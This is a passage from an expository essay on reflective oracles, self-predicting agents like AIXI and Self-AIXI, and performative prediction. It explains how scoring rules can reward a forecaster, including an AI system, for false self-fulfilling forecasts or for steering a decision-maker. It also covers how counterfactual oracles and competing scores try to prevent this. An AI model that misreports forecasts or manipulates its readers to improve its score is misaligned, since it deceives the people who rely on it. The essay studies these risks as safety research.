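The program lists all the questions in order. At stage k, it estimates the probability that the oracle answers yes to each of the first k questions, rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It then runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks for contradictions. If it finds none, it refines the estimates and adds another question. If every way of continuing leads to a contradiction, it goes back and changes an earlier estimate. Because a reflective oracle exists, at least one sequence of estimates never leads to a contradiction. Each stage also has only finitely many options, so the program eventually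 stops changing its choice at any given stage.

### Agents among their own hypotheses

With a reflective oracle, a predictor can belong to the class of programs it considers. Programs that never stop no longer prevent this, because the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs. For example, if a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle assigns output 1 some probability from 0.5 to 0.8. A predictor can find that probability to any desired accuracy by querying the oracle with different thresholds. Ten queries, each halving the remaining range, narrow it to an interval about 0.001 wide. The predictor can then combine all the programs into a mixture that another program with the same oracle can compute.

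Kusum uses this to show that a reflective predictor learns the echo world even if an adversary chooses the actions. Consider a hypothesis that copies the predictor's forecast for each action and assigns probability 1 to each percept repeating the action. This hypothesis is in the predictor's class, because a program with the oracle can compute the predictor's forecasts. Suppose it has a weight of 1/1000. The predictor and the hypothesis give every action the same probability, so they differ only about percepts. The hypothesis has no penalty for percepts, so the predictor's total penalty for them is less than 10 bits. Each time the predictor gives the correct percept a probability of 1/2 or less, its penalty grows by at least one bit, so this can happen at most nine times.

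The hypothesis does not specify how the actions arise, so this works even for actions that no program can produce. Kusum also covers random percepts, including models that specify only a range for each probability. If a process's probabilities always stay within such ranges, the predictor's forecasts approach those ranges with probability 1.

An agent has to choose actions as well as predict. To compare action A with action B, it can ask about a program that outputs 1 with probability

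(V(A) − V(B) + 1) / 2

where V is the expected value of an action on a scale from 0 to 1. If A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes to a threshold of 1/2 and the agent takes A. If the two are equally good, the oracle may randomise, and so the agent does too. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use this method to construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to suitable beliefs about the set. They then show that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies, so players who know they are repeating matching pennies come to play as in an equilibrium.

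The construction is consistent with the impossibility results because it doesn't satisfy their assumptions. The set contains randomised strategies that no deterministic strategy in the set can match in the way Nachbar requires. It also rules out the arbitrary changes to payoffs that Foster and Young consider. The oracle can affect the players' beliefs through the probability it assigns to programs that never stop, which lets two actions have exactly equal value. Foster and Young's objection would still apply if payoffs varied by arbitrary amounts.

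Wyeth and colleagues also use a reflective oracle to complete the theory of Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI from 2023 that is uncertain about its own policy. Self-AIXI keeps one mixture over environments and another over policies it might be following. It chooses only its current action and uses the second mixture to predict what it will do afterwards. The original theory assumed that Self-AIXI's real policy was among the policies it considered, but gave no example of a set for which this was true. The set of all policies that a program can compute with a reflective oracle does contain Self-AIXI's real policy.

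*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) compares Self-AIXI's separate mixtures with a joint mixture over actions and percepts. With a reflective oracle, the two approaches assign any history probabilities that differ by at most a constant factor. An agent that starts by treating itself as separate from its environment can therefore learn that it is embedded, and an agent that starts with a joint model can learn that it is separate.

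Meulemans and colleagues need more from their hypothesis class than Self-AIXI does, because their hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent. They want a class that includes every computable universe, as well as the universes that result when their own agents interact with a computable environment. They show that reflective oracles can provide such a class, and propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor.

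In the alternative construction, the oracle answers whether a single predictor, a mixture over all programs that use this oracle, gives a probability above some threshold that the next bit is 1. Suppose the mixture gave a weight of 0.45 to a program that always outputs 1, 0.45 to one that always outputs 0, and 0.1 to one that outputs 1 only if the oracle answers no when asked whether the prediction is above 1/2. If the prediction were above 1/2, the last program would output 0, and the mixture would give only 0.45. If it were below 1/2, that program would output 1, and the mixture would give 0.55. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the prediction is 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is consistent.

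Programs that never produce another bit contribute nothing to this predictor's forecasts for that bit. An ordinary reflective oracle can assign their probability to either output in a way unrelated to simplicity. But this predictor requires all the agents to share one prior, and each program must limit in advance how many questions it will ask before each output. An agent therefore can't plan exactly over an infinite future, though it can look further ahead and reduce its errors as time passes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that both constructions give their agents a grain of truth.

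Neither construction guarantees a unique set of predictions. The last program in the table has three consistent probabilities, and different reflective oracles can assign different ones, so two players with different oracles might disagree about what the program will do. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all players share an oracle, although they suggest the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of one mind.

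### Accurate predictions and poor choices

Even with a grain of truth, an agent can stay wrong about actions it doesn't take. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with two players who don't know that they are playing matching pennies. The first player, who wins when the sides match, repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads. The first player wins two-thirds of the time. The second wins one-third of the time but could win two-thirds by always playing tails.

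Suppose, though, that this player's prior makes it 90% confident that playing tails would mean never winning again. Playing tails then has an expected value of at most 0.1, compared with about 0.33 for continuing to play heads. So it keeps playing heads, predicts its results correctly, and never discovers its mistake. A prior like this can include the true environment, but the agent never takes the actions that would make it assign that environment a higher probability. Leike and colleagues prove that when players use Thompson sampling instead, the probability that each is playing a nearly best reply approaches 1, even in an unknown game.

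Self-prediction can also make an agent reject a plan it would have carried out successfully. In Wyeth's "sink or swim" example, an agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but it could also choose to drown once it is in the water. Suppose staying is worth 5, reaching the island is worth 10 and drowning is worth −100. If the agent is only 90% confident that it would swim, jumping in has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so it stays and never learns that it would have swum.

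AIXI would jump in, because it assumes that it will choose well later. The same assumption made AIXI take the drug that ruined its next choice. An agent that had learned to predict its own drugged behaviour would value taking the drug at 1 and refusing it at 10, so it would refuse. Predicting its future acts protects an agent when it will lose control of them, but can make it too cautious when it will keep control.

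Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself would choose almost as well as possible, but later marked the theorem as broken. The proof had overlooked that the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of planning steps, there is a computable environment and a way of measuring simplicity for which an agent never settles on the best policy according to its own beliefs, despite having a grain of truth. The result applies to Self-AIXI, which plans one step ahead. Agents that plan further and further ahead avoid this failure.

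### Unlimited computation

All these agents need unlimited computation. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation of the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, although the oracle makes AIXI easier to approximate. A program can approach that agent's behaviour with ever better guesses, but its guess may still be poor when the agent has to act.

Wyeth notes that an agent with this much computation would never need a calculator or scratch paper, so the theory can't explain how a limited agent should use them. Any agent inside a world with limited computation is also limited, and he acknowledges the risk of building a "theory of nothing". He still thinks the idealisation is useful for problems that don't seem to come from limited computation, such as an environment that tampers with the agent's code or contains copies of the agent.

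## Whether rewarding accuracy produces honest predictions

An agent with a grain of truth eventually predicts its observations well, but someone who asks it for a forecast also needs it to report what it expects. The usual method is to pay the forecaster, or train the AI system, with a strictly proper scoring rule. The proof that the Brier score makes honesty optimal assumes that the report does not affect the event's probability. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that a 1956 paper by John McCarthy states this assumption explicitly, and that most work on scoring rules still relies on it.

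### A false forecast with a better score

Suppose a ticket site publishes the probability p that a concert will sell out. A confident forecast makes people buy sooner, so the chance of selling out is f(p) = 0.4 + 0.4p. The only fixed point is 2/3. The site's expected Brier score, for which lower is better, has two parts:

expected score = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first part measures how far the forecast is from the chance it produces. The second measures how unpredictable the concert is once people have read the forecast.

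| Forecast | Chance of selling out | Penalty for error | Unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.006 | 0.202 | 0.208 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

The site gets its best score by announcing that the concert will certainly sell out, although this overstates the probability by 0.2. The announcement makes the outcome easier to predict, which raises the score by more than the error lowers it. The site can publish a probability of 1 while believing 0.8, whereas the runner who could improve her accuracy by despairing had to change her belief to do so.

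### Why changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem

Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a better scoring rule would produce honest predictions. They assume that the forecaster knows how the forecast affects the outcome and that the person paying for the forecast doesn't. Their results depend on the fact that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, the expected score of an honest forecast is a strictly convex function of the forecast probabilities.

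Let G(p) be the score a forecaster expects if she reports p and the chance is p, with higher scores now being better. Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery showed that a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex and each report's expected score follows a tangent to G. If she reports p when the chance is q, her expected score is the height at q of the tangent at p. Tangents to a strictly convex curve lie below it except where they touch it, so for a fixed q her best report is q. But if her report can change q, she may gain by moving q to where G is higher.

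For every strictly proper rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response function whose only fixed point is that probability, but which gives some other report a better score. The construction starts from Leap, where the chance equals the report, so every report is honest. Some other report has a better expected score than the chosen probability, so the forecaster prefers it. Moving the response function slightly towards the chosen probability makes the preferred report false but barely changes its score. For example, with f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p, the only honest report is 0.5, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A report of 1 makes the chance 0.95 and improves the expected score to 0.05.

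Such cases are also typical. If the best report is strictly between 0 and 1, a small change in it can't improve the expected score, which requires

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p)

Here f′ is the slope of the response function, and G′ and G″ are the steepness and curvature of the bowl. For an honest report, the left side is zero. The right side is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the fixed point is exactly at the bottom of the bowl, which is 1/2 for the Brier score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability of either coincidence is zero. The theorem doesn't cover reports of exactly 0 or 1.

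The equation also limits how wrong the best report can be. The error is at most the slope, which measures the forecast's influence, multiplied by the ratio of steepness to curvature. For the Brier score that ratio is p − 1/2, which is never larger than 1/2 in size, so the error can't exceed half the slope. In the concert example, the slope is 0.4 and the error is 0.2, the largest the bound allows.

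### Rules that come close to honesty

A rule with a lower ratio of steepness to curvature should produce a smaller error. If G′(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most the slope divided by K. A large enough K makes the error arbitrarily small. The table applies three rules to the concert.

| Scoring rule | Best report | Chance of selling out | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
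| Logarithmic | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Exponential, K = 40 | 0.683 | 0.673 | 0.01 |

The exponential rule penalizes some errors far more than others. With K = 40, the same small misreport lowers the forecaster's expected score nearly 800 times as much when the chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. A human expert might lose millions of dollars in one case and a few cents in the other, and an AI system trained this way might predict poorly near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

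The exponential rule also gives the forecaster a preference among fixed points. Its G rises with p, so in the bank-run example the newspaper would score best with a forecast near 0.9, which would be very bad for the bank's customers. A mirror-image rule would make the newspaper prefer a forecast near 0.1, but whoever chose the rule would have to know which outcome was better.

With three or more outcomes, no strictly proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function with a given amount of influence. A forecast of two outcomes can move only along a line, but a forecast of three can also move along a contour where honest reports all have the same expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response function in which misreporting along this contour moves the true probabilities toward values where honest reports have a higher expected score, and show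 that this gain exceeds the penalty for misreporting. The unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence. However, when the influence is small, the minimum error in their proof is only about 1.3% of it, so rules that are good enough in practice may still exist.

One simulation study tested the Brier score on 1,000 random linear response functions with five outcomes. It found the best-scoring report for 948 of them and abandoned the rest after two minutes each. The distance between the reported and true probabilities averaged 0.10, and was above 0.076 in half the runs and above 0.138 in a quarter of them. The position of the fixed point predicted the error slightly better than the strength of the influence did. These are toy response functions, and nobody knows how closely they resemble the ways people react to forecasts, but the results show that large errors can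 occur without a contrived example.

### Training that ignores the forecast's effects

A forecaster that maximises its score can have a reason to mislead, but some training procedures never compare the scores that different forecasts would lead to. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) distinguish a performatively optimal prediction, which has the lowest expected loss once its own effects are counted, from a performatively stable one, which has the lowest expected loss when its effects are taken as given. For the concert, the optimal prediction is 1 and the stable prediction is 2/3. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under a strictly proper scoring rule the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that neither optimality nor stability generally implies the other.

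Suppose the ticket site trains a model by publishing its forecast, observing whether the concert sells out, and nudging the forecast towards the result. At a forecast of 0.8, concerts sell out 72% of the time, so the nudges lower the forecast on average. The upward and downward nudges cancel out on average only at 2/3. With the same concerts and scoring rule, the site could instead try different forecasts and keep whichever earns the best average score. It would then find that 0.85 scores better than 0.8 and keep raising the forecast until it reached 1.

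Repeatedly retraining on the latest outcomes works like the pollster's repeated corrections and also leads to 2/3 here. Prediction markets in which each trader has little weight also end up close to fixed points. Reinforcement learning that rewards whole forecasts by their scores pushes toward the performative optimum, and so does searching over training methods and keeping the one with the best total score. The influence of this search is easy to overlook because each method may ignore the effects of its own forecasts.

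Retraining doesn't always converge. In the threshold case, where the event happens only if the forecast is below 1/2, the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge even when predictions only weakly influence outcomes, if the loss lacks curvature. Suppose predictions range from −1 to 1, the outcome is 1% of the prediction, and the loss is the prediction multiplied by the outcome. After a prediction of 1, the outcome is 0.01, so the prediction that minimizes the loss is −1. The next outcome is then −0.01, and the loss-minimizing prediction is 1 again.

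Which target is better depends on what the prediction is for. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, observe that stable models can have much higher losses than optimal ones, and develop methods for finding the optimum directly. A firm that cares only about its own losses might want the optimum. Someone who relies on the ticket site's forecast wants a fixed point, because to them the optimum is a dishonest forecast that earns the site a better score.

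A procedure designed to produce fixed-point predictions may still produce a model that pursues something else. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a system trained only on historical data, which its forecasts could not affect, might choose among forecasts by their expected scores once it can influence events. Its choice would then depend on how it reasons about its report. Oesterheld and colleagues compare a forecaster that uses evidential reasoning, which would choose the performative optimum, with one that believes its report causes its score but is only correlated with the outcome. Under Greaves's deliberational rule, the second forecaster would report a fixed point.

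### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

Another approach is to remove the forecaster's influence whenever its prediction is scored. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes this for AI oracles, which are systems that only answer questions (unrelated to halting oracles or reflective oracles). The worry is that a very capable oracle might choose answers that manipulate its readers.

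A counterfactual oracle gives an answer, and a random event determines whether people will read it. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer. Occasionally the answer is "erased", meaning that nobody ever reads it. An automated system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. Because the oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, its best answer is what it expects to happen in that case.

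That answer is honest, but it describes what would happen if nobody read it. Suppose the concert has a 0.5 chance of selling out if the site publishes nothing. The oracle predicts 0.5, and people reading the prediction raise the chance to 0.6. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same difference between forecast and outcome when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate for this company once people read it. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for those that people read.

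A useful warning often predicts what would happen if nobody read it. For example, someone who asks whether a bridge will collapse wants to know what will happen if nobody repairs it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) says more generally that people who ask about future risks hope the predictions will prompt action that stops them from coming true.

The design has other drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if one answer in a hundred is erased, 10,000 questions provide only 100 lessons. An automatic system must be able to judge the answer, and the oracle must be unable to manipulate that system. Some questions also require people to act without the answer. For example, an oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure. People also mustn't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because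 the first oracle could anticipate this, and its best answer would then depend on a forecast that people do read. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the system plans with. People then lose no answers, but the forecasts depend on how well that model describes a world without forecasts.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

If a forecast affects the outcome only through a decision, the decision-maker can ask for a separate forecast for each option, as AIXI does for its own actions. But when the forecaster is not the decision-maker, the forecaster can lie about one option to steer the choice towards another.

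Hudson explains the problem with an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. A decision-maker wants a good outcome, which has a probability of 0.5 under option 1 and 0.25 under option 2. She chooses whichever option the forecaster rates higher and pays the forecaster by the logarithmic score. Honest forecasts lead her to option 1, where the forecaster's expected score is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for option 1 and 0.25 for option 2, she picks option 2, and the expected score rises to about −0.56. Because she never tries option 1, she can't check the false forecast against its outcome. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this with a single forecaster.

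Hudson's solution is to hire at least two forecasters and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. An option with a more predictable outcome raises everyone's score equally, so no one gains by steering the decision towards it. In one version, the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each option. If one forecaster lies and says 0.2 for option 1 while the other honestly says 0.5, she takes option 1. The liar's expected score is then about −0.92 and the honest forecaster's is −0.69, so the liar loses 0.22 and the other gains the same amount. A forecaster who exaggerates by saying 0.9 for option 2 gets that option chosen but loses more, about 1.19.

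Hudson proves that when forecasters compete for scores that cancel out, the decision-maker takes the option that is actually best for her in every equilibrium, and all the forecasters are honest about that option. Any other symmetric rule with this property must also make the scores cancel out. In a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained with ordinary scores became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competing scores, both overall accuracy and her results kept improving.

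The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and that each treats the others' reports as fixed. The second assumption may fail for copies of one AI system. Two copies that expect to give identical forecasts also expect identical scores, so each expects a reward of zero whatever it reports. As in the twin prisoner's dilemma, an evidential reasoner might see no gain in abandoning a lie that both copies tell, whereas a causal reasoner would see one.

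The rule also gives forecasters little reason to be exact about options the decision-maker won't take. She can fix this by choosing at random among several acceptable options, though she will then sometimes miss the best one. Choosing whichever option the forecasters disagree about would also work in theory, but small honest errors would make her choice nearly random.

Finally, the options must describe everything the forecast could influence. Hudson's example is a professor who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes. A forecaster could still affect the meal by predicting that the professor won't enjoy it, which might lead the professor to order something cheaper. More detailed descriptions create more options, but a search that repeatedly halves the list can handle 1,000 of them in about ten comparisons. The method suits a single decision-maker better than a ticket site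 with thousands of readers, because the site would have to list their possible reactions in advance.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

A forecaster with no wish to mislead can still cause harm, and that harm may be what makes the prediction accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and keeps the treatment for patients with the best prognosis, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who would benefit most.

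Suppose the two groups are equally large and everyone used to receive radiotherapy. Six-month survival was 60% with slow-growing tumours and 40% with fast-growing ones. Without treatment, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20%. Doctors often judge a model by its discrimination, the probability that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. Discrimination rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the model's use has made patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner.

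A prediction that helps prevent harm can also look inaccurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop low blood pressure. If the doctors act on the warning and prevent the low blood pressure, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. A hospital that judged the model only by its accuracy might then stop using it, even though it was saving lives.

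Checking calibration reveals more than checking discrimination. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20% survive, so the check would show that something had changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before its introduction stays calibrated afterwards only if it changes nobody's treatment or changes it only where treatment makes no difference. A loss of calibration therefore shows that the model had an effect, but not whether the effect was good. Their results cover a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one.

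Retraining removes even this warning. The hospital's new model would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the hospital would go on denying them radiotherapy. The prediction would be calibrated, performatively stable and honest. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a similar loop with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients whom a model gives at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives one group of transplant patients 9%, so the hospital denies them ECMO and they die. The retrained model then gives them 0%, and the hospital would keep excluding them even if the technology improved enough to save them.

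Balcarcel and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps by randomly choosing which hospitals or medical teams use it and comparing how their patients do. Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. The alternative is to predict each patient's outcome under each treatment. For fast-growing tumours, these predictions would have shown the hospital 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without it. But the hospital could have learned the 20% figure only from untreated patients, and its own records contained none.
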